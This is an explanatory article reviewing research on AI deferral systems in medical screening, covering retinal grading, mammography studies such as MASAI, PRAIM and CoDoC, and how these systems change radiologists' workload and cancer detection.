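Raghu and colleagues used doctors' existing grades of retinal photographs to study the decision of whether to refer a patient to a specialist. They estimated the error gap for each image with two small networks. To estimate the doctors' error, they took images with at least two grades, split each image's grades into two halves, and trained one network to predict when the halves would give different answers. They trained the other network to predict when the diagnostic algorithm would disagree with the doctors.

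Neither network learned from an independent diagnosis. If all the doctors misread an image in the same way, the first network would treat it as easy. This may be one reason the learned ranking did much worse than a ranking by the true errors.

The test used a smaller set of images, for which doctors had also discussed each case and agreed on a final grade. Raghu and colleagues kept the total number of individual grades fixed and moved them to the images the algorithm did not decide. With 1,000 images and 1,000 grades, for example, each image would normally get one grade. If the algorithm decided 600 images, the other 400 would get two grades each, and the 200 hardest would get a third. The majority answer would then determine each image's grade.

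The best triage gave an error rate of about 3.5 per cent, half a percentage point lower than the algorithm alone. Raghu and colleagues show the results of the learned and ideal rankings only as curves, and don't specify which ranking gave the 3.5 per cent rate.

The learned ranking was also less dependable on a second set of images. On the first set, it selected 44 per cent of the images with no algorithm errors, compared with 35 per cent for a ranking by the algorithm's uncertainty. On the second set, one of three training runs placed two errors near the start of the ranking, which cut the error-free share from 24 to 10 per cent. A clinic that wanted to automate only "safe" images would have to check the ranking on its own patients.

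Human effort was limited in this study, but the doctors did no less work overall, so the only benefit was fewer errors. The doctors graded the images before anyone designed the triage system, so the results don't show how they would grade if they saw only hard images all day. The algorithm dates from 2019 or earlier, and a better one might leave doctors fewer errors to correct.

### Replaying old mammograms

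*Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) used 1.2 million mammography examinations from eight German screening sites. Vara, a Berlin company that sells screening software, funded the work and employed several of the researchers. The AI scores each examination between 0 and 1. It classes examinations below a lower threshold as normal and those above an upper threshold as suspicious, and a radiologist decides the rest. This is rejection learning, because the choice to defer to a radiologist depends only on the AI's confidence.

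The table shows results from two sites that supplied no training data. Sensitivity is the share of cancers found, and specificity is the share of healthy women cleared. The last four rows use the same upper threshold but different lower ones.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Examinations the AI correctly clears |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | – |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
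| Deferral, fewest readings | 88.3% | 95.2% | 73.8% |
| Deferral, main setting | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Deferral, more readings | 90.7% | 93.7% | 53.1% |
| Deferral, most readings | 91.0% | 93.3% | 44.5% |

At the main setting, deferral did better than either the radiologist or the AI alone, although the AI was weaker than the radiologist on average. The last four rows of the table also show roughly how much extra human time helps. Suppose 100,000 women attend and 600 have cancer. Moving from the fewest readings to the main setting takes about 11,000 more readings and finds nine more cancers, with about 900 more false alarms. The last step in the table takes about 8,600 more readings and finds only two more cancers, with about 400 more false alarms. The benefit of extra readings diminishes, as the theory predicts. A programme that gave false alarms much weight might prefer fewer readings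 even if it had the staff for more.

The study shows that the system improves on a single radiologist, but not that it improves on the usual pair. Screening had found every cancer in the data, usually after two radiologists had read the examination, so when the AI caught a cancer that one radiologist had missed, normal double reading had already caught it. The workload saving also applies to only one reader. If the second radiologist still read every examination, a 63 per cent cut for the first would reduce the team's initial readings by just under a third.

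Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) made the comparison with double reading in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*. Their system, CoDoC, comes mainly from researchers at Google. For each past case, it needs the AI's score, the clinicians' decision and the correct answer. It uses these to estimate how often the AI and the clinicians are right at each score, and defers to the clinicians at the scores where they are right more often. CoDoC thus estimates an error gap, but it assigns the same gap to every image with the same score. Relying only on the AI's score also lets it work with commercial products that a hospital cannot modify.

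The main test used mammograms from 25,856 women screened at two English centres between 2012 and 2015. The researchers counted every cancer that a biopsy confirmed within 39 months, including those that screening had missed, so the sensitivities are lower than in the German data.

| | Readings per woman | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two readers, and a third if needed | 2.1 | 67.6% | 96.1% |
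| CoDoC, deferring to that process | 0.7 | 68.3% | 96.9% |
| CoDoC, deferring to one reader | 0.15 | 64.4% | 96.5% |
| AI alone | 0 | 64.9% | 93.9% |

In the second row, human readings fall by two-thirds with no loss of accuracy. False alarms fall by about a fifth on these figures, but by 25 per cent according to the paper's summary.

The result in the third row is less convincing. Among 10,000 women, about 160 of whom would have cancer, this version would find five fewer cancers than double reading and raise about 40 fewer false alarms. Dvijotham and colleagues describe it as more accurate than double reading while using only 15 per cent of one reader's time, but many doctors would not call it an improvement. Their test for "no worse" allowed a margin of five percentage points, which in specificity would mean almost 500 extra false alarms per 10,000 women.

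CoDoC did not always help. The researchers also tested it with five commercial products that read chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis, using data from 23,954 people in Dhaka. With three products, deferral raised specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points but required a human reading for one in every three or four people. It gave no benefit with the two most accurate products. To see whether a better rule could have helped, the researchers fitted a more flexible one to the test answers themselves, and even that barely beat the AI alone. For those two products, the shadow price of a radiologist's time is close to zero, at least if the rule uses only the AI's score.

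The choice of deferral rule can matter as much as the number of staff. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022), in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, added information about the model's uncertainty to an existing deferral method. For detecting fluid around the lungs, the new version matched the old one's accuracy while deferring 36 per cent of patients instead of 69 per cent. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* (2025) reports that a system for grading liver scarring, built on an idea similar to CoDoC's, reduced the need for radiologists by 74 to 92 per cent.

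### The Swedish randomised trial

MASAI provides the strongest evidence of how radiologists behave once AI changes their work, which old records cannot show. The trial, in southwest Sweden, randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard screening between April 2021 and December 2022. When its final results came out in January 2026, it was the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography to have reported results, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*.

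In the study reported in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), AI gave each examination in one group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the scores and, after a first look, turn on marks that highlighted suspicious areas. In the other group, two radiologists read every examination without AI.

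The AI therefore determined how many people would read an examination but never cleared or recalled a woman by itself, so its coverage, in deferral terms, was zero.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next screening or within two years.

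| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The number of readings fell by 44.2 per cent, about the same as in an interim analysis of the first 80,000 women. Most of the fall follows from the reading rule, because only 7.2 per cent of women in the AI group had a score of 10, so the initial reading took about 1.07 readings per woman instead of two. The number of consensus meetings, where two radiologists discuss a difficult case, hardly changed. Hernström and colleagues counted readings rather than minutes, so the saving in time could be larger or smaller than 44 per cent.

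Interval cancers were 12 per cent less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from a 35 per cent fall to an 18 per cent rise. The researchers aimed to rule out a rise of 20 per cent or more, and narrowly did so. This is good evidence that fewer readings did not leave women much worse off, but it does not establish a benefit.

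The increase in sensitivity was significant, but screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, and that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Apart from chance differences between the groups, the other 65 or so must be cancers that would otherwise have been found later or never caused any illness. All of them raise the measured sensitivity. Finding a cancer years earlier may save a life, but treating one that would have stayed harmless does only harm, and two years of follow-up is too short to show which cancers are which.

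Radiologists in the trial's AI group did fewer readings, but they also had the AI's scores and marks to help them. The higher detection rate therefore doesn't show that a second reader adds nothing. To measure the value of the second reading, the researchers would have needed another group in which two radiologists read every examination with the AI's help.

The researchers also did not compare light and heavy working days. The same 16 radiologists read for both groups, rolling a die before each session to choose which group's examinations to read. If a hospital used the reduced workload to shorten its radiologists' sessions, they might read more accurately than in the trial. If it cut the number of radiologists instead, each might read as many examinations as before.

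### What German radiologists did with the AI's advice

Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) studied a commercial version of the system that Leibig and colleagues had simulated. Their paper, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, reports the PRAIM study, which covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 German sites. Vara employees were again among the researchers.

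Two radiologists still read every examination, so the AI did not reduce the number of readings. The software tagged 57 per cent of examinations as normal, and radiologists could open these as a separate list and work through them quickly. The software also displayed a warning if a radiologist cleared an examination it had rated highly suspicious, and this sometimes prompted a second look.

With AI support, radiologists found an estimated 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it. They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 for further tests, compared with 38.3. More than half of the additional cancers were growths still confined to the milk ducts, some of which would never have spread.

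These estimates depend on a statistical adjustment, because radiologists chose when to use the AI. Some used it for the examinations tagged as normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest. Before the adjustment, the AI group had a higher recall rate, at 44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4 in the other group. Eisemann and colleagues checked the adjustment in several ways, and the checks supported their results, but their finding on recalls is less certain than one from a randomised trial.

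In practice, radiologists often overruled the AI. In PRAIM, they accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 warnings they saw (48 per cent), whereas Leibig and colleagues had assumed in their simulation that radiologists would accept every warning. The accepted warnings led to the discovery of 204 cancers. Only longer follow-up will make it clearer how many cancers the rejected warnings might have revealed. Swedish radiologists were told to recall women with extremely high scores unless the finding was obviously a false alarm, yet they recalled only 39 per cent of them.

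Radiologists also sometimes disagreed with the "normal" tag. The AI tagged 154,891 examinations in its group as normal. Radiologists recalled 1,905 of the women in these examinations and found 20 cancers. If nobody had read these examinations, the 20 cancers would have been missed at that screening, but 1,885 women would have avoided an unnecessary recall.

Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if radiologists had skipped every examination the AI tagged as normal. Readings would have fallen by 56.7 per cent and recalls by 15 per cent, and the detection rate would still have been 16.7 per cent higher than without AI. The AI would have made some decisions alone, as in true deferral, but the researchers devised this scenario after the study and nobody tried it on patients.

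The saving in time would also be smaller than the saving in readings, because radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on an examination tagged as normal and 67 seconds on any other. In the AI group, skipping the tagged examinations would have removed 59 per cent of the readings but only about 46 per cent of the reading time. Some of that time may already have been saved, since the tag probably led radiologists to read faster.

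### Other ways to change the number of readers

In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, two radiologists and an AI assessed the same women, so researchers could compare several combinations of them. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 systematic review, reports that one radiologist and the AI found 4 per cent more cancers than two radiologists did, with a margin of error from no difference to 9 per cent more. The AI alone found about 2 per cent fewer than two radiologists, which could easily be chance. Replacing one of the two radiologists with AI halves the initial human readings, but examinations that the AI flags can still go to a consensus meeting.

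*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026) examines adding AI to two radiologists instead of replacing one of them. This may find more cancers, but it can only add to the number of consensus meetings. In the Korean AI-STREAM study, a single radiologist read each examination, so there was no second reading for AI to save. According to *Ten Years*, AI support raised the detection rate in that study from 5.01 to 5.70 per 1,000 women.

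*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* (2025) reports that after Denmark's screening programme began using AI routinely, readers' workload fell by 33.5 per cent and detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 women.

The systematic review averaged the results of MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and AI-STREAM and found a 13 per cent increase in detection, but it advises against using the figure because the three studies addressed different questions. An average workload saving would be even harder to interpret, because the saving depends largely on the reading rule.

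### When there are not enough readings

The table compares how the main studies treated human work.

| Study | What the AI did | Change in human work | Limit on human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raghu and colleagues | Decided some images alone | Same total, moved to harder images | Fixed number of grades |
| Leibig and colleagues | Decided the cases it was confident about | 63% fewer readings for one reader | None |
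| Dvijotham and colleagues | Decided cases where clinicians had no advantage | From 2.1 to 0.7 readings per woman | Possible, but not tested |
| Hernström and colleagues | Chose one or two readers | 44% fewer readings | None |
| Eisemann and colleagues | Sorted examinations and gave warnings | Two readings for every woman, as before | None |

Only Raghu and colleagues started with a fixed amount of human effort, and they used recorded grades. In the other studies, researchers chose a rule for medical reasons and then counted the resulting work. Radiologists read every examination the rule sent them. The results therefore don't show what happens to patients when a rule requires more readings than the staff can provide.

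An AI could easily flag a different share of examinations than planned. The Swedish researchers set their AI to give about a tenth of examinations a score of 10, but it gave that score to 7.2 per cent. Radiologists therefore had fewer second readings than planned, but an error in the other direction would have given them more.

Such errors matter more when the AI takes over more of the work. Suppose the share of examinations that the AI flags as difficult rises by seven percentage points. In the Swedish design, each of these needs one extra reading, so the initial workload rises by 6 to 7 per cent. With CoDoC, about a third of women go to a double reading and the AI decides the rest, so the same change would raise the human workload by about a fifth. A hospital that had cut its staff to match the average saving would find this larger increase much harder to handle.

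A severe shortage would also take a hospital outside the conditions the Swedish researchers tested. For 1,000 women, their rule requires about 1,072 initial readings. If the radiologists have time for only 800, the hospital would still have 200 unread examinations after dropping all 72 second readings. It must then make those women wait or let the AI clear some of them without a radiologist. The trial provides no evidence about either choice. The German scenario suggests that examinations tagged as normal would be the safest to leave to the AI, but it assumes that radiologists would read the rest as they did before.

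Researchers could measure the effect of a hard cap directly by randomly assigning screening sites to different limits on daily readings and deciding in advance what happens to examinations above the limit. They would need to record waiting times and minutes of work as well as cancers and false alarms. The Swedish trial, with about 53,000 women in each group, could only just rule out a 20 per cent rise in interval cancers, so testing four levels of capacity with similar precision would take more than 200,000 women.

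As a cheaper first step, researchers could divide the existing English examinations that Dvijotham and colleagues used into simulated working days, cap the readings on each day and leave the rest to the AI. This would estimate how many cancers would be missed under each cap. It would not show how radiologists read when they know that the AI will decide every case they do not reach.
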